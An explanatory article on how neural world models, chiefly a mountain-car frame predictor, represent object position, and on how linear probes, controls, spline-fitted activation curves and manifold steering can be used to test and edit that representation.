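# How neural networks represent the position of objects in simulated physical systems, and how that representation can be used to steer and test them

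## What it means for a network to represent a position

A neural network that learns to predict a simulated physical system, such as a car rolling in a valley, comes to contain information about where the objects in that system are. The network acquires this information through training rather than from a programmer. Training adjusts the network until its predictions are accurate, and the next picture of a moving car is hard to predict without some internal record of where the car is now. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, want to know what form this record takes and whether editing it will move the car in the pictures the network then produces.

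The record consists of numbers. Each layer of a network computes a new list of numbers from the list before it, and the list that one layer computes for one input is an *activation*. Just as two numbers locate a point on a sheet of paper, 64 numbers locate a point in a space with 64 axes. Nobody can draw that space, but distances and straight lines work there as they do on paper. Each picture of the car therefore becomes a point in activation space. If the car moves slowly from left to right over a series of pictures, the points trace a path. Whether that path is straight or bent matters a good deal for editing the record.

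A *world model* is a network that predicts the next state or the next frame of an environment, usually given an action. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) describes such models as central to robot planning and model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error with the help of a learned model of its surroundings. A world model that works from images usually has an *encoder*, which turns an image into an activation, and a *decoder*, which turns an activation back into an image. The part that predicts sits between them.

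To find out what an activation contains, a researcher can train a *probe*, a small separate model that takes activations as input and predicts a known quantity such as the car's position. The usual score is R², the share of the variance in the true positions that the predictions account for; a perfect probe scores 1. *Steering* means changing activations while the network runs to change its output. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, from the interpretability research company Goodfire, describes the typical method as adding a scaled "steering vector" to the activation, which shifts it along a straight line. Goodfire's companion post, *The World Inside Neural Networks*, gives the example of a vector for truthfulness, which is the average activation for several true statements minus the average for similar false ones.

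Probes and steering support different claims. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the formation of a representation (a probe can read the information) from its use (later layers rely on the information to compute the output). A good probe score is evidence only of formation. Evidence of use requires an intervention, which means changing the activation and checking whether the output changes to match. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines both requirements by defining a "feature" as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and causally affects how the concept shows up in behaviour.

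### A direction or a place on a curve

"Geometric structure" leaves the shape open. The best-known proposal for filling it in is the *linear representation hypothesis*, on which a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space and the strength of the concept is the distance along that direction. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, an activation h(x) for an input x is then roughly a sum,

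h(x) ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

where each φ is a fixed direction, itself a list of numbers as long as the activation, and each α says how strongly that concept is present in this input. To measure one concept, multiply the activation by φ entry by entry and add up the products. To increase the concept, add some more of φ. If a network stored the position of a car this way, a car further to the right would sit further along one direction, and adding a fixed amount of φ would move the car by the same distance wherever it started.

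The idea has a long record of partial success. Lee and colleagues trace its appeal to 2013, when Mikolov and colleagues found that the difference between a language model's vectors for "king" and "queen" was close to the difference between "man" and "woman". Its current name caught on after a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues. The survey reports a Google Scholar count of two new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Some of the evidence concerns position. In 2024, Gurnee and Tegmark used linear probes to read the latitude and longitude of places from language models.

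The hypothesis does not hold for every concept, though. The same survey collects counterexamples: language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle, others that arrange numbers in a spiral, and a recurrent network that encodes a symbol's position in a sequence by concentric shells. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, the kind behind current chatbots, but adds that directions approximate some features well over a useful range. The weaker claim, that *some* concepts are linear, is safe but nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that the counterexample was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim of linearity to name the model, the layer, the feature, the data and the error it tolerates. For example, an experiment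 could refute the claim that the car's position is linear at the output of a particular encoder on a particular set of frames.

The word "strength" fits position poorly. Sentiment or politeness can be absent or present to varying degrees, but a car is always somewhere, and position 0 is a place like any other. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) distinguishes two definitions of linearity. The weaker one requires only that a feature correspond to activations along a single direction. The stronger one also requires that features add and that doubling a feature double its representation. A network could represent a coordinate along a straight axis and satisfy only the weaker definition.

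Alternatively, each value of a concept may correspond to a point on a curve. Such a curve is an example of a *manifold*, which is a smooth curve, surface or higher-dimensional analogue inside a larger space. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) treats this as an extension of the linear picture: activations are still sums, but each part lies on a low-dimensional manifold instead of along a single direction.

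Suppose a network's activations consist of only two numbers, and it stores a position s between 0 and 1 at the point (cos πs, sin πs). As s grows from 0 to 1, the point moves along the upper half of a circle of radius 1, from (1, 0) through (0, 1) to (−1, 0). The number s is the *intrinsic coordinate* of the curve. It specifies where a point lies along the curve, whereas the cosine and sine specify where it lies in the whole space.

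Suppose we want to move the object from s = 0 to s = 1, passing through the middle. *Linear steering* follows the *chord*, the straight segment between the two end points. Halfway along it, the activation is the average of (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which is (0, 0). This is the centre of the circle, at distance exactly 1 from every stored state, and no ordinary input produces anything like it. Such points are *off-manifold*, and we can't predict how the rest of the network will treat them. *Manifold steering* first changes the intrinsic coordinate to ½, then finds the matching point on the curve, (cos π/2, sin π/2) = (0, 1). That is exactly the activation the network would compute for a real object in the middle. This route is longer, with an *arc length* of π against 2 for the chord, but every point on it is a state the network can handle.

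If the network had stored position on a straight line, at (1 − 2s, 0), then (0, 0) would have been the right answer for s = ½. Because both codes have the same end points, a researcher has to look at the states in between to tell which one the network uses.

Moving in a straight line between two points on the semicircle causes little error when the move is short. If two positions differ by d, the midpoint of the chord between their representations misses the semicircle by 1 − cos(πd/2). This is about 0.012 for d = 0.1, about 0.29 for d = 0.5, and the full radius for d = 1. Someone who tests a steering method only on short moves could easily conclude that the code is straight.

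A linear probe can mislead in the same way. If positions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best linear probe on the semicircle uses only the horizontal coordinate and reaches an R² of 96/π⁴, or about 0.986, with every estimate within a tenth of the range. But the probe's direction is a poor one for steering. Pushing the activation one unit left from the top of the arc, at (0, 1), moves it to (−1, 1), about 0.41 away from the nearest stored state. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) treats linear storage and linear readability as separate parts of the hypothesis, and leaves open when a non-linear code can be read linearly, as the semicircle very nearly can.

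The answer also depends on which quantity we look for. The semicircle stores cos πs along a straight axis and s along a curve, although each can be calculated from the other. Lee and colleagues describe a real example from 2023, in which Nanda and colleagues probed a network trained on records of Othello board games. Linear probes for "black piece or white piece" were right only 62 to 75 percent of the time, while probes for "my piece or your piece" reached 99 percent. The network had represented the board linearly all along, but in terms the researchers had not at first thought to use.

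### The mountain-car world model

Unlike an invented code, a trained network doesn't come with a formula for how it represents position, so it helps to begin with a system where the true position is known for every picture. Wurgaft, Rager and their colleagues chose mountain car, a standard reinforcement learning exercise that dates back to Andrew Moore's 1990 doctoral thesis on robot control. A car sits in a valley and has to reach a flag on the right-hand hill.

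The rules, as Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car* documents them for the widely used Gymnasium library, fit in two lines:

velocityₜ₊₁ = velocityₜ + (action − 1) × 0.001 − cos(3 × positionₜ) × 0.0025

positionₜ₊₁ = positionₜ + velocityₜ₊₁

The subscript t counts time steps. The action is 0, 1 or 2, for pushing left, doing nothing and pushing right, so the middle term changes the velocity by −0.001, 0 or 0.001. The last term is the effect of gravity in a valley shaped like a sine wave, with its floor near position −0.52. Position runs from −1.2, where there is a wall, to 0.6, and velocity from −0.07 to 0.07. On the steepest part of the slope, gravity is two and a half times as strong as the engine, so the car must first roll up the left side to gather enough speed to reach the flag. Each episode starts with the car at rest between −0.6 and −0.4 and ends when the car reaches position 0.5 or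 after 200 steps.

Goodfire's network is a world model, which the researchers trained to predict the next picture rather than to choose actions. They trained it on random sequences of actions and left out the game's objective, reaching the flag. Any record of position in its activations is there because it helps with prediction.

A frame is a colour image of 128 × 128 pixels with three numbers per pixel, or 49,152 numbers in all. The encoder is convolutional, meaning that it passes small filters across the image to pick out local patterns, and it reduces the frame to 64 numbers:

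zₜ = LayerNorm(enc(xₜ))

Here xₜ is the frame at time t, enc is the encoder and zₜ is its output, the activation in which the researchers looked for the car. The paper's main text calls this output vₜ, which is easy to confuse with velocity, but its appendix uses zₜ. Layer normalisation shifts and rescales the 64 numbers so that their average is 0 and their spread is 1. Apart from any learned rescaling afterwards, this gives every activation the same length, so the encoder cannot represent a larger position by scaling up all 64 numbers together.

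The predicting part of the network takes in this activation together with the action:

hₜ = GRU([zₜ ; e(aₜ)], hₜ₋₁)

The action aₜ enters as e(aₜ), a list of 16 numbers that the network learns for each of the three actions. The square brackets join the two lists end to end into one list of 80 numbers. GRU stands for gated recurrent unit, a layer that keeps a memory of 64 numbers from one step to the next. Learned gates control how much of the old list, hₜ₋₁, carries over into the new one, hₜ. Memory is useful here because the next frame depends on both the car's position and its speed, and a still frame shows the position but does not directly show the speed.

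The decoder then produces the prediction:

x̂ₜ₊₁ = xₜ + dec(hₜ)

The hat marks x̂ₜ₊₁ as a prediction, which training compares with the true next frame xₜ₊₁. The decoder output dec(hₜ) is only the change between frames. The hills and the sky do not move, so the decoder only has to remove the car from its old place and draw it in the new one. Because the prediction always includes the old frame, editing an activation can alter the picture only by altering this change.

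Wurgaft and colleagues built this small model to see whether an approach they had used on a language model, steering it along curves for weekdays, months, letters and ages, also worked on images. They also had larger world models in mind. If the activations of such models have a usable geometry, moving along it might change a model's estimate of the world's state, and therefore the future it predicts. They report that a linear probe recovers position from the mountain-car encoder with an R² of about 0.95, which is high but lower than a perfect semicircle would give.

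## Testing whether position can be read from the activations

A probe score, such as the 0.95 for the mountain-car encoder, depends on the network and also on which frames the researchers collected, which layer they took activations from, what kind of probe they fitted and which frames they held out for testing. Changing these choices can raise or lower the same encoder's score by several points.

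### Collecting frames with known positions

The simulator supplies the true positions, so the main decision is how to drive the car. Episodes start near the valley floor, and a car that pushes left and right at random mostly stays there. A probe fitted to frames from random driving would have almost no examples from the hillsides.

Wurgaft and colleagues ran 100 rollouts of at most 200 steps, which gives up to 20,000 frames, and chose one of two driving policies at the start of each. With probability 0.7 they used a "noisy momentum" policy, which pushes in the direction the car is already moving but takes a random action 40% of the time. One random action in three also pushes that way, so the car is pushed along its direction of motion on roughly three steps in four, and its swings should grow. In the other 30% of rollouts, a square-wave policy alternated between full left and full right,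 with a fixed period of between 5 and 25 steps. Near the valley floor, gravity acts like a spring of stiffness 3 × 0.0025 = 0.0075, so a small free swing takes 2π/√0.0075, or about 73 steps. The square-wave pushes reverse much faster than that, so they mostly shake the car back and forth slightly, and probably added slow frames from low in the valley. The researchers then passed every frame through the trained encoder and labelled the resulting activation with the car's true position.

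Good data must cover combinations of position and velocity as well as the full range of each. If every rollout came from one competent driver, the car would be on the upper right slope only during its final run at the flag, always moving right. A probe on a layer that holds both quantities, such as the memory of the recurrent unit, could then score well on position by reading velocity. Including frames in which the car passes the same place slowly, quickly and in both directions removes that shortcut. For the same reason, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, collected a separate evaluation set of 1,000 episodes of 100 steps each, driven by a smoothly varying random signal, instead of reusing the behaviour of trained agents.

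### Choosing a layer and fitting the probe

Wurgaft and colleagues probed the output of the mountain-car model's encoder rather than its recurrent memory. Researchers often fit a separate probe at each layer of deeper networks and compare the scores, as they have done for large video encoders.

Their probe was a *ridge regression*, a linear fit with a penalty on large weights. It chooses a list of weights w and a constant b that make this sum as small as possible:

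Σᵢ (pᵢ − w·zᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²

Here pᵢ is the true position in frame i, zᵢ is the activation for that frame, and w·zᵢ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. The first term is the squared error over all frames. The second is the penalty, with λ setting its weight. After subtracting the averages from the activations and the positions, the answer has a closed form,

w = (ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹ Zᵀp

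where Z is a table with one row per frame and one column per activation entry, p is the list of positions and I is the identity matrix.

The penalty is necessary for this encoder. Because of the layer normalisation, any 63 of the 64 numbers determine the last, so ZᵀZ has no inverse and infinitely many sets of weights fit the data equally well. Any λ above zero makes the solution unique.

The researcher then applies the probe to frames that played no part in the fit and computes

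R² = 1 − Σᵢ (pᵢ − p̂ᵢ)² / Σᵢ (pᵢ − p̄)²

where p̂ᵢ is the probe's estimate and p̄ the average position. Guessing the average every time scores 0, and doing worse than that gives a negative number. An R² of 0.95 means that the typical error is √0.05, or 0.22, of the standard deviation. If the car had spent equal time everywhere between −1.2 and 0.6, that would be an error of about 0.12, some 6% of the track.

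The car moves at most 0.07 per step and usually much less, so consecutive frames are nearly identical, and a random split puts near-copies of the training frames into the test set. Holding out whole episodes avoids this. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider fit their probes on 80% of episodes and test on the rest. The mountain-car paper doesn't report a split, regularization penalty or control for its probe. But a probe with 64 weights fit to thousands of frames can overfit very little, so the position score would probably change little under a stricter test.

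The same kind of probe recovered velocity from the encoder with an R² of about 0.90, which is more surprising because the encoder sees one frame at a time. If the picture depends only on the car's position, the activation does too, and the best possible estimate of velocity is the average over all frames at that position. Cars cross the valley floor in both directions, so that average should often be close to zero there. A score of 0.90 would require position to account for 90% of the variance in velocity, which seems hard to reconcile with rollouts designed for broad coverage. Perhaps the frames carry some visual trace of speed, or perhaps velocity depends on position more strongly in the rollouts than intended. Wurgaft and colleagues do not discuss this discrepancy. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's probes failed to recover velocity at all when they cut the input of two other world models from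 three frames to one, on the task of swinging up a pole hinged to a cart.

### Controls

That failure gives an error of about 130% relative to a *shuffled-label* control. The control is a second probe of the same kind, fitted to the same activations but with the true values randomly shuffled, so it can learn which values are typical but not which activation goes with which value. An error of 100% means that the real probe did no better than the control, and 130% means that it did worse, presumably because it fitted chance patterns in the training episodes. With their normal inputs, the three families of world model that Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested gave errors of 0 to 7% for positions and angles in most conditions, and 3 to 22% for velocities. Supplying the true velocities as an extra input reduced the velocity error to 1 or 2% in the two models that had failed.

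Shuffling rules out luck, but it doesn't show whether the network made position easier to read. To test that, a researcher can fit the same probe to the raw pixels. In mountain car, a linear probe on pixels could do very well. Once the unchanging background is subtracted, a sum of the pixel values weighted by horizontal coordinate follows the centre of the car. Position may well be harder to read linearly after the encoder than before it, in which case we can infer little from the score of 0.95 about what the network gained from training.

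The comparison with raw pixels is more informative in a scene with several moving parts. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) measured how accurately linear probes could locate a simulated robot hand and an object from the features of four encoders trained on internet video. Always guessing the average position gave an error of 210.5 mm for the hand and 189.0 mm for the object. Probes on raw pixels reduced these errors to 33.6 and 84.1 mm, and probes on the features of V-JEPA 2, one of the four encoders, reduced them to 11.4 and 9.8 mm. Pixels alone therefore account for most of the reduction in error for the hand, and the encoder helps more with the object.

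An *untrained network*, with the same architecture and its initial random weights, is a stricter baseline. Random filters garble an image, but moving a car in the image still changes the activations, so a probe may predict its position fairly well. Only the improvement over that score is due to training. Features from a general-purpose image network serve a similar purpose. *Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy* (2026) compared the activations of a robot world model with features from a standard image classifier. In one manipulation task, probes on both missed the object's position by 30 millimetres, so training on the task had not made the position any easier to read linearly.

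Another control is to leave a whole region of space out when fitting the probe, then test the probe there. Suppose a linear probe is fitted to the semicircle code from the mathematical example, (cos πs, sin πs), using only positions in the left half, from s = 0 to ½. Its R² there is 0.999, and no estimate is off by more than about 0.01. But when the object is at the far right, at s = 1, the probe places it at 0.49, near the middle. Testing the probe on the right half reveals this error, but testing it on a random split of the left half cannot. On the mountain-car track, one could fit the probe without the upper right slope, for example, and then test it there.

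### Linear probes, nonlinear probes and their history

Finally, a probe's score depends on its *capacity*, meaning how complicated a function it can compute. A probe with enough layers could locate the car from raw pixels, so its score would reflect the probe's own computation more than the information in the activations. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the activations, so if it succeeds, they already encoded the position in a simple form. If it fails but a small nonlinear probe succeeds, the activations contain the position but encode it nonlinearly, for example along a curve or mixed with other information. Researchers therefore often report scores for both the linear and nonlinear probes.

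Probe capacity mattered in one of the first well-known cases, a 2022 study in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on written records of Othello games without ever showing it a board. Small nonlinear probes could recover the contents of the squares from the network's activations. Linear probes did poorly, and so did probes on an untrained copy of the network. Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes worked if the pieces were labelled "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white, so the network did not represent the board only in a nonlinear code, as the first results had suggested.

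Gurnee and Tegmark used linear probes to read the latitude and longitude of places from language models' activations, and nonlinear probes did little better. They also ran the held-out-region test, leaving out whole countries or states. The probes did noticeably worse on the held-out regions but still better than chance, which suggests that part of the original score came from learning roughly where each cluster of places belongs.

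Researchers have since shifted from doubting whether such information exists to questioning what a network does with it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a network on the orbits of planets. It predicted trajectories well, but when they adapted it to related physics problems, it did not apply Newton's laws.

### Position in latent world models

Most recent measurements of this kind come from *latent* world models, which predict the next activation instead of the next image. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) trained a small one that turns each frame into 192 numbers, without using any information about positions. Giving every frame the same activation would make the next one trivial to predict, so a second term in the training objective spreads the activations out.

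The comparison included two other designs, PLDM and DINO-WM. PLDM also learns its encoder from scratch, while DINO-WM uses a frozen image encoder, DINOv2, already trained on about 124 million pictures. The test environments were Push-T, where a dot pushes a T-shaped block across a plane; TwoRoom, where a dot moves between two rooms through a door; and Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube. The table gives the correlation between true and estimated values, first for a linear probe and then for a nonlinear one.

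| Quantity | DINO-WM | PLDM | LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T: position of the dot | 0.977 / 0.999 | 0.955 / 0.993 | 0.974 / 0.998 |
| Push-T: position of the block | 0.997 / 0.999 | 0.938 / 0.994 | 0.986 / 0.999 |
| Push-T: angle of the block | 0.979 / 0.995 | 0.745 / 0.972 | 0.902 / 0.990 |
| TwoRoom: position of the dot | 0.824 / 0.999 | 0.996 / 1.000 | 0.996 / 1.000 |
| Cube: position of the robot's hand | 0.996 / 0.999 | 0.974 / 0.993 | 0.991 / 0.998 |
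| Cube: joint velocity | 0.763 / 0.852 | 0.115 / 0.536 | 0.095 / 0.386 |

Position is easy to recover in every case. Velocity is hard to recover from the two models that learn their encoders from scratch, as expected for encoders that process single frames. DINO-WM's better velocity score is surprising for the same reason as the mountain-car score. Maes and colleagues attribute it to the richer features of the pretrained encoder, but a single frame can indicate velocity only if the recorded motions are regular enough for pose to predict it. A scripted routine collected the Cube data, so the motions may be that regular.

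The benefit of adding a nonlinear probe is clearest in the TwoRoom row. For DINO-WM, the linear probe's correlation of 0.824 corresponds to an R² of at most about 0.68, while the nonlinear probe is almost perfect. The activations therefore contain nearly all the information about the dot's position, but a linear probe can't recover all of it. A reader who saw only the linear score would conclude that DINOv2 represents the position poorly.

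A probe's predictions can have a constant offset or the wrong scale without lowering their correlation with the true positions. For the dot in Push-T, DINO-WM's linear probe has a slightly higher correlation than LeWorldModel's, but its mean squared error is 1.888, compared with 0.052 for LeWorldModel's. R² would have penalised the larger error.

Probe scores depend on the evaluation protocol, so they may not be comparable across studies. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, independently rebuilt LeWorldModel for TwoRoom. On 4,000 held-out frames, with 80% used for fitting and 20% for testing, a ridge probe reached an R² of 0.9977 and a nonlinear probe 0.9994, in line with the original results. The probes recorded in Singh's training logs were fitted to far fewer frames and had scored between 0.9305 and 0.9974 on the same encoders. Those scores made one version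 of the model look about 0.05 worse than another, but the gap shrank to 0.0006 when both were tested under a single protocol. Singh trained each version only once, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

The rebuild is also relevant to the untrained-network control. The high position score appeared within the first pass through the training data, and even in runs whose predictor never settled. Being able to read the dot's position from an encoder is therefore poor evidence that the model has learned how the dot moves.

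The number of frames also affects probe accuracy in harder environments. On Cube, *PhyLatent* (2026) fitted ridge probes for the physical state with different shares of the training data. LeWorldModel's R² was 0.268 with 1% of the data, 0.694 with 10% and 0.744 with all of it. The paper's own model, which uses physical quantities during training, went from 0.610 with 1% to 0.874 with all of it. Its lead shrank from 0.34 to 0.13, so a comparison made with few frames mostly measures how little data a probe needs to find the information, and many frames are needed to measure how much information there is.

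Linear and nonlinear scores can move in opposite directions. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) added an extra training target to a JEPA-style world model and fitted probes to 50,000 activations per environment. In the TwoRoom environment, the linear score got worse with the extra target, while the nonlinear score improved. Whether this is a better representation of position depends on whether the system that uses the activations can decode nonlinear relationships.

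### What a high score leaves open

Even a perfect linear score leaves the shape of the code undetermined. Suppose a network stores a position t between 0 and 2π at the point

(cos t, sin t, 0.1t)

These points form a helix, like one turn of a spring standing on end. A linear probe with weights (0, 0, 10) multiplies the third number by ten and gets t exactly, so its R² is 1. It would also pass every control above, including the one that holds out a region.

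The two ends of the track are at (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0.63). The straight-line distance between them is 0.63, which is less than the distance between the points for positions 0 and 1. Along the curve, they are 2π × √1.01, or about 6.3, apart. Someone who judged the distance between positions by the straight-line distance between activations would wrongly conclude that the ends of the track are neighbours, and could not detect the mistake from the probe score.

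Editing the activation with this probe also goes wrong. Suppose we start at t = 0 and push the activation along the probe's direction until the probe reads π. Only the third number changes, so the activation becomes (1, 0, 0.31). The true state for π is (−1, 0, 0.31), which is 2 away on the far side of the helix. The nearest states on the curve are about 0.31 away and belong to positions around 0.03 and 6.25, just inside the two ends of the track. The probe now places the object in the middle of the track, but a decoder that relies on the first two numbers would be more likely to draw it at one end.

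The linear and nonlinear scores differ because noise affects the two probes differently. If each of the three numbers is off by about 0.05, the linear probe multiplies the error in the third by ten, so its estimate is off by about 0.5. A nonlinear probe can use the angle that the first two numbers form, which gives an error of only about 0.05, except near the ends, where the angles coincide.

*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) fitted a ridge probe to predict position from a trained model's activations, using 350 rendered positions in TwoRoom. On another 150 positions, the probe had an R² of 0.9922. Distances between the decoded positions correlated with true distances at 0.99, but straight-line distances between the activations themselves did not rise consistently with true distance. This is a problem for LeWorldModel-style planners, which choose actions that bring the predicted activation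 as close as possible to the activation of the goal.

Models with nearly the same probe score can perform very differently on tasks. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compared four versions of LeWorldModel on Push-T with identical ridge probes. R² for the state of the scene was 0.89 or 0.90 in all four, but the share of tasks completed ranged from 49% to 93%.

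## Recovering the shape of the position code

We can find the shape of the position code, which a probe's score doesn't show, from the labelled frames used to compute that score. If we sort the activations by the car's true position, we can follow the path they trace and measure it. Goodfire reports that when its researchers plotted the mountain-car encoder's activations, the points formed a string, with nearby car positions next to each other along it.

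### Fitting a curve through binned averages

Individual activations scatter around the string, so Wurgaft and colleagues averaged them before fitting a curve. They divided the range of positions, from −1.2 to 0.6, into 100 bins of width 0.018, and computed the centre of each bin:

μ_b = (1/n_b) Σ zᵢ

The sum runs over the n_b frames whose true position falls in bin b, and zᵢ is the activation for frame i. Empty bins were skipped. An episode ends when the car reaches 0.5, so the last five or six bins probably held few frames or none.

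Choosing the number of bins involves a compromise between distortion and noise. The average of points on an arc lies slightly inside the arc, so wide bins flatten the curve. On a semicircle, ten bins pull the centres inward by 0.4% of the radius, and 100 bins by only 0.004%. But narrow bins contain fewer frames, so their averages are noisier. With at most 20,000 frames, 100 bins hold an average of at most 200 frames each, and those on the upper slopes presumably hold far fewer.

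The next step is to pass a *smoothing spline* through the centres. A spline is a chain of polynomials, usually cubic, joined so that the curve has no kinks. Each of the 64 activation entries gets its own spline as a function of position, and the 64 values together give a point γ(p) in activation space for every position p. In the standard formulation, the spline for entry j minimises

Σ_b w_b² (μ_b,ⱼ − γⱼ(p_b))² + λ ∫ γⱼ″(p)² dp

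where p_b is the position of bin b. The first term measures how far the spline misses the centres, and the second measures how much it bends. With λ = 0 the curve passes through every centre, noise included, and with a very large λ it becomes a straight line.

Wurgaft and colleagues set the weight w_b to √n_b. The random error in an average of n frames shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so multiplying each miss by √n expresses it relative to the expected error. Sparse bins on the upper slopes therefore affect the curve less than crowded ones near the floor. They do not report the amount of smoothing.

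The car's position, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is the intrinsic coordinate. Evaluating the spline at a position gives the activation for that position. To find the position for a given activation, one searches for the position whose point on the curve is closest to that activation.

This procedure always returns a curve, even for an untrained network, because the researcher supplies the order of the bins. The evidence that the mountain-car curve fits well is a three-dimensional plot in which it closely follows the activations. A stricter check would measure how much of the activations' variance the curve explains in episodes not used to fit it.

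### What the averages hide

Frames in the same bin can show cars moving at different velocities. If the encoder's output varies with velocity, as the velocity probe's R² of 0.90 suggests, averaging removes that variation. Suppose an encoder stores position s and velocity v at

(cos πs, sin πs, v)

The activations then fill a curved band. Where cars pass equally often in both directions, the average velocity is zero, so the centre of the bin represents a car at rest. If cars seldom stop there, the centre lies in a gap between two groups of real activations. On the upper right slope, where successful cars are mostly heading for the flag, the average velocity is positive. Moving an activation along the fitted curve therefore changes both position and velocity.

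Wurgaft and colleagues found a hidden dimension of this kind in a language model. For questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", they had averaged the activations of all prompts with the same answer, and the seven averages formed a circle. In a follow-up on Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model from Meta, they also grouped the prompts by the number of days added. The groups for 1–5, 6–10, 11–15 and 16–20 days formed separate circles, arranged roughly as a cylinder, and the model was less certain of the answer when the number was larger. Grouping the mountain-car frames by velocity as well as position would similarly test whether the averages form a surface rather than a curve.

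### Open and closed curves

A spline can be open, with two ends, or closed into a loop. In the language experiments, Wurgaft and colleagues used open splines for letters and ages, which have a first and a last value, and closed splines for weekdays and months, which repeat. The car's track has two ends, so an open spline suits the car's position.

However, the mountain-car curve looks closed when plotted. The activations for a car at the left wall, near −1.2, lie next to those for a car at the goal, which the paper places near 0.4, even though the two positions are at nearly opposite ends of the track.

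A closed spline fitted to these points would look convincing but give a bad position coordinate, because it would join the wall to the goal, and a short step along the curve there would move the car across the whole valley. To choose between an open and a closed curve, a researcher can compare the gap between the ends with the usual distance between adjacent bin centres. If the gap is much larger, the curve is open. If the two are similar, the activations alone can't show which curve is right, and the researcher has to rely on knowing that the track has a wall at one end and a flag at the other.

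### Distance along the curve and across it

Because of the fold, arc length and chord length can differ greatly for the same pair of positions. For positions p and q, with p < q, they are:

arc(p, q) = ∫ₚ^q ‖γ′(u)‖ du

chord(p, q) = ‖γ(q) − γ(p)‖

The double bars denote the length of a vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The derivative γ′(u) is the rate at which the activation changes as the car moves, so the integral gives the distance along the curve. In practice, one cuts the curve into short pieces and adds their lengths. For the language-model curves, Wurgaft and colleagues used 150 pieces between each pair of averages.

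Noise lengthens an arc much more than a chord. If the true distance between neighbouring bin centres is δ and each centre has a random error of about δ, the typical step between them grows to √3 δ. The arc through the unsmoothed centres would then be about 70% too long, while the chord between distant positions would hardly change. This is another reason to smooth the spline.

Wurgaft and colleagues chose 50 evenly spaced anchor positions on the track and tabulated the arc and the chord for each of the 1,225 pairs. To display the tables, they used *multidimensional scaling*, which places points in a few dimensions so that the straight-line distances between them match a given table as closely as possible. For example, it can reconstruct a rough map of a country from the distances between its cities. The classical version squares the distances, subtracts the row and column averages, adds back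 the overall average and multiplies by −½. The coordinates are the leading eigenvectors of the resulting table, scaled by the square roots of their eigenvalues.

With arc lengths, the 50 positions fell in their correct order along a one-dimensional path, while with chords they formed a three-dimensional shape and were visibly out of order. The chord result is the informative one, because arc lengths along any curve, even an untrained network's, would have given the same ordered line. Arc lengths add up, so the distance from the wall to the flag is the distance from the wall to the valley floor plus the distance from there to the flag. Points on a straight line can therefore reproduce all of these distances exactly.

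### The correlation with "behaviour"

The paper's broader claim is that distances between activations match distances between a model's outputs. A language model that answers a question about weekdays gives a probability to each day, and Wurgaft and colleagues took these probabilities as its behaviour. The mountain-car model outputs a picture instead, so they constructed a distribution over positions from the encoder's activation z:

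F_b(z) = exp(−‖z − μ_b‖ / τ) / Σ_c exp(−‖z − μ_c‖ / τ)

Here the centres μ are 128 points on the fitted curve, evenly spaced in position, and the *temperature* τ is 0.5. This formula, a *softmax*, turns distances into probabilities that sum to 1. A centre 0.5 further away than another gets 37% as much probability.

The researchers averaged these distributions over the frames in each position bin, took the square root of every probability and fitted a second spline. They measured length along it in units of *Hellinger distance*,

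d_H(P, Q) = ‖√P − √Q‖ / √2

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Over the 1,225 pairs, arc length in activation space correlated with arc length in this behaviour space at r = 0.99. Chord length in activation space correlated with it at only 0.06.

The 0.99 is largely built into the calculation. The recurrent layer and the decoder play no part in F, which depends only on the encoder's activation and on the curve fitted to such activations. Suppose the curve is nearly straight over a distance of about 0.5, its centres are closely and evenly spaced there, and no other stretch passes nearby. Then F is close to a two-sided exponential distribution that peaks at the activation's place on the curve. Moving the activation a small distance δ along the curve shifts the whole distribution by δ, which gives a Hellinger distance of approximately

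δ / (2√2 τ) = 0.71 δ

Summed over many small steps, the behaviour arc is about 0.71 times as long as the activation arc, regardless of what the decoder would output. Sharp bends, uneven spacing and stretches of the curve that lie close together change this ratio, but we should still expect a high correlation from the formula.

Even without this formula the correlation would tend to be high, because both arcs are longer when two positions are further apart. Suppose one code stores a position u between 0 and 1 as u, and another stores it as u². The second code barely changes at the start of the track and changes twice as fast as the first at the end, yet the distances they assign to random pairs of positions correlate at 0.91. In the language experiments, Wurgaft and colleagues left out pairs of points on the same path between two averages because they thought these would inflate the correlation,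 but all 1,225 mountain-car pairs lie on one curve.

The language results are better evidence, because a language model's probabilities come from its own later layers.

| Task | Arc length and behaviour | Chord length and behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |
| Mountain car | 0.99 | 0.06 |

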